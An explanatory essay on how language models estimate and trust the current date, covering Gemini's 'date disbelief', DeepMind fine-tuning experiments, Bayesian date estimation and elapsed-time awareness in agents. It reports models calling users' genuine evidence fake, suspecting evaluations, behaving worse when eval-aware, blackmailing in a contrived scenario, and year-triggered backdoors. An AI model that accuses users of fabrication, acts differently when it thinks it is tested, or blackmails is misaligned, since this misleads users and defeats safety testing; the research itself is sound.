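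Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the hidden causes. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of them with one of the two prompts, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3. But asking a model to reason step by step can make it do worse, as Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. They used a stricter measure, which required the model to pick the correct answer for the earlier date. On that measure, adding "Let's think step by step" halved GPT-4o's success on hidden causes, from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the model recalls the later events as it writes out the steps. The same phrase made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons before it answers.

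Having the model state its cutoff in one short sentence before answering helped more, raising GPT-4o's success to 64.6%. Adding a second sentence, in which the model recalls relevant facts and their years, raised success a little further for all three models tested.

Success rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same basic prompt, and with any change of answer counted as a success, GPT-4o scored 14% on the hidden causes in Gao and colleagues' study and 57% on those in Asai and colleagues'. The later study kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which probably explains much of the difference.

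Asai and colleagues also built a simpler test from 900 wars, battles and other events since the 13th century, using only events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They told the model that its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, then asked whether such an event had ever occurred. With the basic prompt, it wrongly said yes in 25–33% of cases. The rate fell to 9–11% when the model first stated its cutoff and recalled relevant facts. Anyone using this method to test a model's forecasts would therefore have to expect leaks in about one answer in ten, even when the question explicitly names the event.

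## Why do some models refuse to believe the date?

Telling a model the right date helps only if the model accepts it. Date disbelief is the rejection of a true date or of evidence for it. The best-documented cases involve Google's Gemini models, and the most famous happened on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access to Gemini 3 Pro and told it that the year was 2025. According to his account, quoted in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it articles and images from 2025, it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It called real Wikipedia entries fakes, listed the "dead giveaways", and cited tiny details in Google image search thumbnails as further proof.

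Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once it could search, it accepted the date. BusinessGhana reports that the model confirmed the headlines he had given it, including one about Warren Buffett's investment in Google's parent company, and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." The headlines were the same, but they now came from a tool instead of the user.

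Karpathy thinks he may have been using an earlier version of the model with a stale system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the developer and the user gave the model different dates, and siding with the developer was not absurd. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 3 would reject a correct date in its system prompt. But an old date doesn't explain why the model claimed to find giveaways of fakery in genuine pictures.

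### Correct answers from doubtful reasoning

Jeff Kaufman gives clearer examples in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). In February 2026 he asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in the reasoning that Google displays with the answer, it treated the search results as satire or an alternate reality because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. When he asked which language models were the most advanced, it described GPT-5.2 in its reasoning as speculative, although Kaufman was using GPT-5.2 at work.

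He also asked about the vice president hosting a podcast from the White House. The model reasoned that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it. Its prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the model took this as further evidence. So an outdated prompt can't explain this case, though it might explain Karpathy's.

Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it took a long time to do so. A model that takes its facts from the search results will name the same head of a department whether it treats 2026 as hypothetical or real, so a test that scores only the answers would miss the disbelief.

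The disbelief does more harm when the answer depends on whether the date is real. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, raoul describes showing a model a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model treated the log as buggy. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Google's coding agent added references to his website with made-up links that didn't work.

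Two older threads show that the problem did not begin with Gemini 3. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user sent Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone showing the date in March 2025, and the model called it hypothetical. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model noticed dates in 2025 and blamed the clock on the user's computer. People post on such forums when something goes wrong, so we can't use the threads to estimate how often it does.

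Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, described a similar experience on the forum LessWrong. According to the review that quotes Karpathy, she asked Gemini 3 to edit her writing about recent events. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model treated the newsletter as fiction in its reasoning, partly because it took GPT-5 for an invented model. It then returned the edits she wanted without mentioning this.

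Blair also found that Gemini mistook ordinary use for an evaluation, a test developers run to see how a model behaves. During a casual coding task, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at between 10% and 65%. At other times it said it was more than 99% likely to be in a simulated environment, and searching the web often made it more confident. These figures probably overstate the suspicion, since asking a model whether it is being tested suggests that it might be. But in Kaufman's examples, nobody had suggested a test to the model.

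### Why would a later date look like fiction?

One possible explanation starts from the training text. For any year y, let R be the number of genuine reports in the corpus that treat y as the present, and F the number of stories, forecasts and other texts that only imagine it. The share of imagined texts is then

F / (F + R).

Suppose a corpus ends in December 2024 and contains 1,000 texts about imagined events in 2023 and 1,000 about imagined events in 2026. It also contains 999,000 genuine reports from 2023, so the imagined share for that year is 0.1%. It has no genuine reports from 2026, so the imagined share for that year is 100%, and would be even if the corpus contained only one such text.

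If a developer stops collecting text before 2026, the training data contains no genuine reports from that year, so the model may learn that a 2026 date is a sign of fiction. The pattern holds in the training data only because of when collection stopped. Once in use, the model will receive genuine documents from 2026 every day.

This would explain why more evidence can fail to help. The texts about 2026 that the model saw in training were all imagined, so it could take each new article from 2026 as imagined too. This would also explain how a correct date in the prompt could make the model more suspicious in Kaufman's example.

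The contents of the documents probably matter too. A renamed department or an assassination may look like satire to a model whose training text ends before the event, whatever the date on the page. Researchers could separate the effect of the contents from that of the date by giving a model dull documents with late dates and surprising documents with early dates.

Every training corpus ends at some date, so this explanation predicts some disbelief in every model. It doesn't account for why Gemini would show more than others. Two other possible explanations involve what developers do after pre-training.

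A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether the suspicion is a side effect of defending the model against prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or document in the hope that a model will follow them. These attacks often try to convince the model of something strange about its situation, so training it to resist them could also make it distrust strange but true information. This explanation fits Karpathy's experience, in which the model accused him of a trick, better than Blair's, in which it politely edited what it took to be a story.

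Blair suspects the cause is reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results on many tasks. If most of those tasks resemble evaluations, the model may learn to assume that every situation is an evaluation. She adds that this could have raised its test scores, which would have given Google little reason to notice the problem.

### One base model, several teachers

In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published experiments on where this behaviour, which they call "date confusion", comes from. Their test uses 800 prompts that ask a model to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model then judges whether the reasoning or the answer expresses doubt that it is 2026.

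The researchers studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, often written by another model, called the teacher. Google's Gemini 3 Flash doubts the date after SFT on Google's examples, while Ai2's Olmo 3 does not after SFT on Ai2's examples. But the two models differ in their pre-training, prompts and example answers, so this comparison alone can't show which difference is responsible.

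To find out, the researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the Olmo data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the answers. One set of answers came from the original Olmo data and was written by two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Date disbelief appeared only when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers.

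The base model's training text and the prompts were the same every time, so neither pre-training alone nor the prompts can be the cause. If a lack of genuine reports from 2026 were enough to make the model doubt the date, it would have done so whichever teacher it learned from. Pre-training may still supply a tendency to doubt the date, which Gemini's answers strengthen and other answers suppress.

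Learning from an outdated teacher model's answers isn't enough to make a model disbelieve the date. DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B both came out in early 2025, so neither had seen any news from 2026, yet a model trained on their answers accepted documents from that year.

The result also bears on Blair's explanation. In a separate comparison, the team at Google DeepMind found that Gemini models with only pre-training and SFT scored much like the released versions on most safety-related measures, including how often they seemed aware of an evaluation. Reinforcement learning on the released models therefore seems to have added little. But it could have made an earlier Gemini model suspicious, and later models could have learned the suspicion through SFT on that model's answers. The experiments start with a teacher that already doubts the date, so they can't show how the first model came to doubt it.

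### Why removing the bad examples hardly helps

When the researchers mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date disbelief rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. They then looked for examples that mattered more than the rest, using a model to pick out the 734 of 10,000 prompts for which the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. The table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the others.

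| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Prompts removed | Olmo | No |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Prompts removed | Gemini | Yes |

Gemini's answers to about 7% of the prompts were enough to cause the disbelief. Deleting those examples would not cure it, because the other 9,266 Gemini answers also produced it (last row), although hardly any of them can have mentioned a date.

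The third row differs from the last only in having Olmo answers to the prompts with dates, so examples of a better way to handle dates seem to fix the problem. Without them, the model has to infer from unrelated answers how to treat a document from 2026. When most of those answers come from Gemini, it treats the document as Gemini would.

How it does this is still unclear, but the researchers consider two explanations possible. The answers without dates may contain mild forms of the same habit that a filter would miss, such as questioning whether a user's premise is true. Alternatively, the model may infer from the answers what sort of assistant writes them and adopt the rest of that assistant's character, including its distrust of dates.

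They do count the results as evidence against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher model's traits from unrelated data. That effect depends on both models starting training from the same initial weights, which Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The trained models also doubted the date less often than their teachers, so they did not simply copy the trait.

No other group of examples affected date disbelief more than its size would predict. The other groups tested included the 2,327 prompts for which an answer mentioned that it might be in a simulation, and this result counts against the idea that doubting the date is just one symptom of a general suspicion about simulations. They also included the 210 prompts for which one of the answers was a refusal. That result doesn't support the prompt-injection theory, but it is a poor test of it, because refusing a harmful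 request is a different skill from ignoring planted instructions.

These are preliminary results from one base model. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test of open models and found that two versions of Gemma, Google's open model, doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did. The commenter didn't have the original 800 prompts, so the two tests may not measure quite the same thing. Still, the result suggests that a weaker form of the problem exists outside Google, as we would expect if the cause is training text.

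Another commenter, replying to Kaufman, proposed training models on a document explaining that their knowledge will be months out of date and that the news will surprise them, as it would surprise a person who had spent those months in a cave. The Google DeepMind results give some reason to think this could work, since a few hundred good examples about dates outweighed thousands of Gemini answers. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 already does something similar by stating when the model's knowledge ends.

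### What about newer models?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, which describes a later model, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as March 2026 but warns that its knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025. Such a model has seen genuine reports from 2026 and may accept a document about one subject while doubting a document about another from the same week. If the explanation from training text is right, the dates it doubts should also be later. A newer model would then appear to have overcome the problem in a test with documents dated 2026, but would still doubt a document from 2027.

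The Google DeepMind experiments don't cover Gemini 4 or the latest GPT and Claude models. Phan and Nguyen's tests provide some indirect evidence about models close to them. GPT-6 gave far fewer outdated answers when a question began with a recent date, so it did not ignore the date. But this doesn't show that it believed the date, since Gemini 3 Pro answered Kaufman correctly while treating 2026 as a fiction. To show that a model accepts the date, researchers would have to look at its reasoning or give it a task like the one with the log, in which disbelief changes the answer.

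### When is it reasonable to doubt a stated date?

People do give models false dates. Novelists set stories in 2040, programmers test software with made-up dates, and researchers routinely do the same. Van Adrichem and colleagues used years as late as 2250 in their prompts. A model that accepted every date would also be easy to mislead, for instance by a student who says that an exam ended yesterday and asks for the answers.

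Karpathy's model had some reason for doubt, because a user can fake an article or a photograph, and without a search tool it had no independent way to check. But it was wrong to conclude that the evidence was fake just because it could be, and then to claim that it had found proof. Doubting that the year was 2025 also gave it no reason to be sure that it was 2024.

A model that can't check the date can often still do the task. It can summarize a report without believing it, and one sentence noting that it can't confirm the events would be enough. When the answer depends on the date, such as whether a legal deadline has passed, the model should state the date it is using and ask the user to check it.

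How much a model should trust a date also depends on how often its source is wrong. A date that a program inserts into the system prompt is usually right, while one that a user mentions in passing may be part of a story.

A model has no reason to doubt a date just because it is later than the training text, since people always use a model after its training text ends. But if that text includes genuine reports from March 2026, a prompt that gives today's date as January 2025 must be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 still accepted such a date in Phan and Nguyen's tests. That may have been the most helpful response, since whoever wrote the prompt presumably wanted it. Some models, then, reject the actual present date even though a model can accept a past date that is impossible.

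### Safety tests

To predict how a model will behave when its actions have real effects, developers usually test it in invented situations. A model that recognises a situation as invented may behave better than it would in real use, and the developer will then think it safer than it is. Several commenters on Kaufman's post joked that if the world stays strange enough, the model will always suspect a test and therefore always behave well.

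However, suspicion does not always improve behaviour. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists a Google DeepMind team post by Senthooran Rajamanoharan titled *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. A model might behave worse because, if it thinks the people in a scenario are fictional, it has less reason to avoid harming them and may treat the scenario as a puzzle to solve or a part to play.

The experiments on example answers offer some support for this. Alongside date disbelief, the researchers studied a contrived scenario in which a model could blackmail somebody. Training a model on Gemini's answers to 540 prompts involving role-play, and on Olmo's answers to the rest, was enough to make it blackmail. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to play a role. But the role-play answers had no special effect on date disbelief, so the experiments don't show that doubting the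 date leads to blackmail.

Disbelief can also affect an agent over a longer period. A commenter on the same research describes a case from AI Village, a project in which several models work on computers for weeks at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that a hostile adversary was manipulating its environment and wrote a manifesto about the "irrefutable proof" it had found. The case resembles Karpathy's because the model treated its observations as evidence of deception, though the date was not in dispute.

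A model that assumes everything is staged makes the same assumption in tests and in real work, so a test may predict its behaviour quite well. The prediction can fail when something changes the assumption in only one of them. For example, a developer might test a model without a search tool and then release it with one. In the test the model would think it was in a fiction, but in use a search might convince it that the world was real, as happened with Karpathy.

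The stated date can also affect how a model behaves. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave differently depending on the year given in the prompt. A tester can look for such differences by running the same scenario with several dates from before and after the end of the model's training text, then comparing what the model does and how often its reasoning mentions a test.

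## What should a model believe about the date when nobody tells it?

A language model that receives no date can still estimate one, because it has some idea of when its training text ends and people only use it after that. The estimate is a sum:

current date = training cutoff + wait before release + time in use so far.

After a model's training text ends, there is a wait before release while the developer finishes training the model and tests it. More time then passes between the release and the user's question. A model that takes the end of its training text for the present treats both periods as zero, although nobody can use it that early.

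### How long models wait and how long people use them

Anthropic publishes enough dates to calculate the wait between training cutoff and release for several of its 2026 models. *Claude Fable 5.1*, for example, gives June 2026 as the model's training cutoff and 1 September 2026 as its release date. The waits in the table start at the end of the cutoff month.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
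| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 2½ months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Under 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 months |

The cutoffs for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The release dates, except those of Fable 5 and 5.1, are inferences from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the earliest day each model might retire. These dates are right only if Anthropic always promises not to retire a model for a year after release, as it does for Fable 5 and 5.1. The cutoff for Opus 5 is the date through which Anthropic considers its knowledge reliable, so its training text may end later and the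 actual wait before release may be shorter.

Other waits have been much longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024, more than 13 months earlier.

People also keep using models for a long time. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 16 months after its training text ended. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, more than two years after that model's training text ended, but still let paying subscribers use it afterwards.

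A model's use probably varies over its life. Fable 5 was the newest Fable model for only 12 weeks, and Fable 5.1 for ten. Many people who chat with Claude in an app will switch to the newest model immediately, while a programmer who has built software on an older one may keep it until Anthropic retires it. Anthropic supplies the date in its apps, so a Claude model that isn't given one is probably running in a programmer's software, where old models stay in use longest.

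### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's training text ends on 1 December 2025, that the model is equally likely to be released 6 or 12 months later, and that people use it equally in each of the 12 months after its release. The table shows how many of those months fall in each year.

| Wait | Release | Months of use in 2026 | Months of use in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 June 2026 | 7 | 5 |
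| 12 months | 1 December 2026 | 1 | 11 |

The probabilities for the current year are then

P(2025) = 0

P(2026) = ½ × 7/12 + ½ × 1/12 = 1/3

P(2027) = ½ × 5/12 + ½ × 11/12 = 2/3.

The average wait is 9 months and the average time in use is 6 months, so the average date is 15 months after the cutoff, or 1 March 2027. Fine-tuned models tend to give the year in which their training text ends, which in this example would be 2025 and never correct.

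Now suppose the model notices a clue that is four times as likely in 2026 as in 2027, such as a user's remark about a product that was new in 2026. Before the clue, the odds of 2026 against 2027 were 1 to 2. Multiplying by four makes them 4 to 2, so the probability of 2026 rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The model should also raise its probability of a 6-month wait from 1/2 to 11/16, because a date in 2026 fits an early release better.

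Without a date or any other clue, the model can't adapt its answer to the particular day on which each user asks. It should therefore spread the probability evenly over a year of use, if equal numbers of people ask in each month, and give the answer that would be right most often. Here that answer is "2027", which is right for two-thirds of them.

The model is uncertain about how long it waited for release and about how long it has been in use since, and these uncertainties are rather different. *Against Self-Location* (2024) describes somebody who wakes without an alarm and doesn't know the time. The paper calls this uncertainty only "superficially self-locating", because in every possible world the sleeper wakes exactly once that morning, so a full account of what happened would settle the time. The model's uncertainty about the wait is similar, and a developer could remove it by stating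 the release date in the system prompt. The model would still be uncertain about its time in use, because people ask it the same question in June and in November of the same world, and even a complete history of its use would not show which of those questions it was now answering.

### Why the cutoff is probably later than it seems

The calculation assumes that the model knows its training cutoff, but models often put it too early, as several did in the tests by Pęzik and colleagues. One reason is that training text contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff, so a model that judges its cutoff by how much it knows about each month will tend to choose too early a date. The training text also can't contain much about the finished model, but it may contain plenty about older models and their cutoffs, so a model asked for its own cutoff may well repeat one of theirs.

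Sometimes the developer supplies the wrong cutoff date. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, gave June 2024 as its cutoff because a hidden system prompt contained that date. It also declined to "state reliably" what had happened since. Another user got it to recount news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. Estimating the present date by adding 15 months to the prompt's cutoff would give autumn 2025, months before the model's release.

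Unless a model has a reliable statement of its cutoff, it should move its own estimate of the cutoff later. Remembering an event is stronger evidence than failing to remember one. If the model clearly recalls the result of an election in October 2025, its training text can't end before then. Recalling nothing from November is only weak evidence that the text stops in October. Events announced in advance need more care, since a model can know the dates of the next Olympics without having read any reports from them.

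If a model places its cutoff too early, that error adds to the error from ignoring the wait before release and the time in use. In the worked example, a model that placed its cutoff four months too early and took that date to be the present would be 19 months behind on average.

### What happens when a certainty expires

The usual rule for revising beliefs is conditionalisation. When a person learns some evidence E and nothing else, their new probability for a hypothesis H should equal the old probability of H given E:

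P_new(H) = P_old(H | E).

*Dynamic Beliefs and the Passage of Time* (Bradley, 2013) illustrates this with someone who thinks rain is 90% likely if there is a thunderclap. If they hear one, they should become 90% confident of rain. The clue in the worked example changed the probabilities by the same rule.

Under conditionalisation, no evidence can change a probability of 1 or 0. This is reasonable for a claim such as "the atomic number of lead is 82", which doesn't become false later, but it doesn't work for claims about the current time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Perry's professor, who is certain at 11.30 that it is not noon. If he updates by conditionalisation, he will never come to believe that it is noon, however often he looks at the clock, and he will miss his meeting. Namjoong Kim showed in 2009 that Richard Jeffrey's more flexible rule, which also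 allows for uncertain evidence, has the same problem.

Bradley's solution is to separate learning from the passing of time. He keeps conditionalisation for learning and adds a second rule, mutation, for beliefs that change only because time has passed. At midnight, somebody who has kept track of the time goes from believing "today is Monday" to believing "yesterday was Monday". They have learned nothing they were unsure of, and nobody would say they had changed their mind. Bradley's example of pure mutation is a person watching the hands of a clock in a silent room with the curtains closed. If the person had lost track of the time and then looked at a watch, they would be learning the time, and conditionalisation would apply.

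A language model can't keep track of time between training and use, because its weights don't change. When it receives a question, it is like a person who has lost track of time and looks for a watch.

### The prisoner

Losing track of the time can affect beliefs about other things too. In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), the philosopher Frank Arntzenius imagines a prisoner who has no clock and whose fate depends on the toss of a fair coin. A guard has agreed to signal the result by turning off the cell light at midnight for one outcome and leaving it on for the other.

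At 11.30 p.m. the light is on, as it would be in either case. But by now the prisoner isn't sure whether midnight has passed. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that it has. If the guard were going to turn the light off, there would be a 20% chance of finding it off already, so seeing it on counts slightly against that outcome. His confidence that the light will stay on all night should rise from 50% to

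0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%.

This is odd, because early in the evening he could already predict that he would see the light on at 11.30 and that his confidence would go up. Normally, someone who knows they will later have good reason to believe something should believe it now. Arntzenius concludes that such principles have exceptions when someone might lose track of time.

Bradley (2011) disagrees, arguing in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* that the passage of time alone should not change beliefs about lasting facts. The argument has some merit, because the prisoner also loses his certainty about the hour, and his new confidence about the coin depends on that loss. A prisoner with a good watch would stay 50% confident about the coin until midnight.

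The calculation applies to a model without a date, whoever is right about the principle. Suppose a company has announced that it will close a service at the end of 2026 unless it finds a buyer, and the model gives a sale a probability of 50%. A user then mentions using the service today. If the model assumes that it is still 2025, the remark is no evidence of a sale. If it instead gives 2026 a probability of 1/3 and 2027 a probability of 2/3, the remark should raise its probability of a sale to 75%. A wrong belief about the date can therefore lead to wrong beliefs about the world, even when the user hasn't mentioned the date.

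### Waking from a coma

In *Belief update*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a rule that combines the two kinds of change. A person first shifts their old beliefs forward by the time that has passed, then conditionalises on any new evidence. If they were certain that it was Sunday, and now think there is an 80% chance that one day has passed and a 20% chance that two have, they should give Monday a probability of 80% and Tuesday 20%.

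The hard part is deciding how far to shift. Schwarz imagines a patient who, before a medically induced coma, is 90% confident it will last a week and 10% confident it will last a day. When she wakes, she feels strongly that only a day or two have passed. But she knew beforehand that she would feel this way in either case, so the feeling is no evidence of how long the coma lasted, and she should remain 90% confident that it was a week.

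A rule that relied on her feeling would give her a badly wrong answer. Suppose that, based on that feeling, she assigns a probability of 90% to one day and 1% to a week. The one-day coma then gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the week-long one gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. She would be 91% sure she had been asleep for a day.

A model's training text makes late 2025 look like the present whether the user is writing in June 2026 or November 2027, so that impression should not affect the model's estimate of how much time has passed. The model should base the estimate on what somebody could have predicted before its release, such as the usual wait before a release and the usual length of use after it.

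Schwarz's rule is for a person who updates from one moment to the next, and a model with fixed weights can't do this between training and use. Either the developer has to train the model to expect a gap, or the model has to work out the shift each time it answers. Some other proposals that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes fit this situation more easily. For instance, Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham have a person carry over beliefs that stay true, such as "it rained on Wednesday", and work out the rest from those. Similarly, a model's weights supply mostly dated facts, and the model has to work out where it is in time relative to them.

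Many philosophers reject all such rules and hold that beliefs about the time should depend only on present evidence. Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality*, finds the usual arguments for this view unconvincing. The dispute matters less for a model than for the coma patient. Whatever the model knows about its cutoff and typical waits is available when it answers, so that knowledge counts as present evidence on either view.

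### How far a clue should move the estimate

A model should give a lot of weight to a user's direct statement of the date. Suppose that users who mention the current year give the right one 95% of the time, and that the rest are writing fiction, testing the model or mistaken. Such a user is then at least 19 times as likely to say "it's 2026" in 2026 as in 2027. In the worked example, that statement would raise the probability of 2026 from 1/3 to at least 90%.

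The example gives 2028 a probability of zero because it assumes that nobody uses the model for more than a year. Conditionalisation can't raise a probability of zero, so the model couldn't believe a user who said that it was 2028. It would have to treat every newspaper from 2028 as a mistake or a fake, much as some models have treated real documents from after their cutoff. The long use of Opus 3 is a good reason to give some probability to dates several years ahead.

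A file's date mainly sets a lower limit on the present date. If a file really dates from 1 October 2026, today can't be earlier than that. In the worked example, this rules out the four months from June to September, and the probability that it is 2026 falls from 1/3 to 1/5. A model that simply used the file's date as the present date would move its estimate the wrong way. However, people work on new files more often than old ones, so a file's date also makes the dates soon after it more likely. How the two effects balance depends on the file. A draft that the user is still editing is better evidence for a date close to the file's own than a scanned contract is.

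Search results set a lower limit in the same way, provided the model uses the publication date and not the date of an event the page describes. A search for the latest news gives much better evidence than a single old page. If many results come from the same day and none from later, the date is probably that day or soon after. Copies of the same article should together count as roughly one piece of evidence.

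An instruction to pretend that it is a certain date is not evidence of the actual date. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes telling four models to behave as though the date were 6 February 2026, while OpenAI's servers added the actual date. GPT-5.2 answered 6 February and GPT-5-mini answered 12 February, both with high confidence. GPT-5.2 did what the developer wanted, but it would need the actual date to decide whether a real payment was late.

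### A best guess with its uncertainty

In the worked example, a good answer to "What year is it?" would be that it is probably 2027 but may be 2026, and that the model has no clock to check. "2025" would be wrong for every user. "I can't know" would be true but would leave out information the model has and the user may need. If the user insists on a single year, the model should say 2027.

If a user asks the age of a relative born on 1 January 1950, the model can use the same estimate to answer that the relative is probably 77 and possibly 76. In a letter, it can leave the date blank for the user to fill in. If the user asks whether they can still appeal against a fine, the model should ask for the date, because a guess isn't good enough.

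Guessing too early a date is also usually worse than guessing too late a one. A model that guesses too early may present an old price or law as current, while one that guesses too late may add an unnecessary warning that its information could be old. A model deciding whether to give such a warning should therefore lean towards the later date.

Developers' published guidance mostly covers models that are given the date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) relies on a date that the software fills in, as the prompt for Claude Opus 5 does. Under the Fable prompt's instructions, the model should neither confirm nor deny claims it can't check about events after its cutoff. This is sensible for news, but staying neutral about the date would be too cautious, since a model can be almost certain that it is being used after its cutoff. That prompt also warns that users can switch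 models mid-conversation, so an earlier message that gives a different cutoff may be accurate for the model that wrote it.

OpenAI advises programmers who need current information to connect the model to web search or to their own files. Google's advice for Gemini 3 Flash includes adding a line such as "Remember it is 2025 this year" to the prompt, which has to be updated every year. None of this guidance covers how a model should estimate the date when it is given neither the date nor a search tool.

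## Can models tell how much time has passed?

A language model that has today's date may still be unable to tell whether the user's last message arrived a minute ago or a month ago. To work that out, it needs the current time and a record of when that message arrived.

A model receives tokens in order and numbers their positions, but these numbers don't record how much time passed between tokens. Token 501 follows token 500 whether the gap was a hundredth of a second or, if token 501 begins a new message, a month. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an active state, in which the model processes input and writes, from a standby state, in which it computes nothing. A model on standby therefore can't register the wait.

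### A flight price at 9:00

Suppose a user asks an agent for the price of a flight, and at 9:00 the agent calls a search tool that returns a fare of €240. The user then asks, "How much would two tickets be?" If this message arrives at 9:02, €480 is a good answer, but if it arrives two days later, the agent should search again.

If nobody records the times, the model receives the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for treating them differently. The table shows how much each kind of record would help.

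| Times in the context | What the model can work out about the gap |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| The date, written once at the start | Nothing, since the date stays the same however long the user is away |
| The time of the search only | Nothing, since the question could come at any later time |
| The time of the question only | Nothing definite, since the search could have happened at any earlier time |
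| Both times | Two minutes or two days |

Knowing the gap still doesn't settle whether to search again. That also depends on how fast fares change and how much an outdated one would cost the user. Suppose, for illustration, that this fare changes at random, on average once every 12 hours. The probability that it has changed at least once after t hours is

1 − e^(−t/12),

which is 0.3% after two minutes and 98% after two days. If an outdated fare would cost the user L and a new search costs c, the agent should search when

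(1 − e^(−t/12)) × L > c.

If using an outdated fare is 100 times as bad as running an extra search, the agent should search again once the probability that the fare has changed passes 1%, which takes about seven minutes. If the user is about to pay, an outdated fare might be 1,000 times as bad, and the agent should search again after 43 seconds. In that case, it should run a new search even for the question at 9:02.

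Most chatbots probably don't have both times. *Before You Continue* (2026), a study of time-sensitive safety in chat assistants, reports that, as far as its authors know, widely used chat products don't attach a time to each message. At most, they put the current date or time in the system prompt.

### Would a person check again?

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tests the decision in the flight example on a larger scale, using TicToc, a data set of 1,864 conversations in 76 kinds of situation. Each conversation ends with a question that an earlier tool result might answer, and has three versions that differ only in the delay before that question. The delays averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours for fast-changing information such as share prices, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months for slow-changing information such as regulations.

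At least five people judged each version, deciding whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly agreed. They scored each model by averaging how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people wanted that. A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, as does one that never calls it.

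Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. A model could get this small advantage over chance without any sense of time, by guessing that a share price is more worth checking than the radius of a planet. With a timestamp on every message, some of the larger models improved, but none scored above 65%. The timestamps made most models call the tool more often, whether or not people wanted a new call, without making them much better at judging when to call it.

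The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the delays were similar in length. They may have been estimating elapsed time from the number of turns. That estimate is unreliable, because a user can send ten messages in two minutes, or send one and come back two days later.

The Qwen3 models mostly didn't consider the times in their reasoning. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, so arithmetic doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. Adding a reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to check helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but hardly helped most other models.

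Training the models with direct preference optimisation worked better. This method takes pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts a model's weights to make the preferred one relatively more probable. Here one response called the tool and the other answered directly, and examples on which people agreed more strongly counted for more. All five trained models, which had 3 to 8 billion weights, improved greatly on 26 kinds of situation absent from the training set. But the test delays came from the same ranges as the training delays, so a crude rule such as "check after any gap of several hours" could account for part of the gain.

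The 18 models are now old, but *Before You Continue* found related failures in tests from November 2026. It looked at requests that would break a time-dependent safety rule. A minimum wait between two doses of a medicine is one such rule. Models caught fewer than a third of the violations, although most of the conversations included explicit evidence of the time. With only the current time, or no time at all, they caught 18.6%. Timestamps on every message doubled the catch rate compared with the current time alone. Even then, models often calculated the elapsed time correctly but did not check whether it mattered.

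Su and colleagues found the same gap between calculation and advice in their study of users who return to a conversation after an appointment has passed. Four of their five models answered at least 69 of 70 simple date questions correctly. The researchers then examined 346 responses from those four models in which the model had the current time and its reasoning was visible. In 342 of these responses, the model noted in its reasoning that the appointment had passed, but in 116 of those 342 it still told the user to prepare for it.

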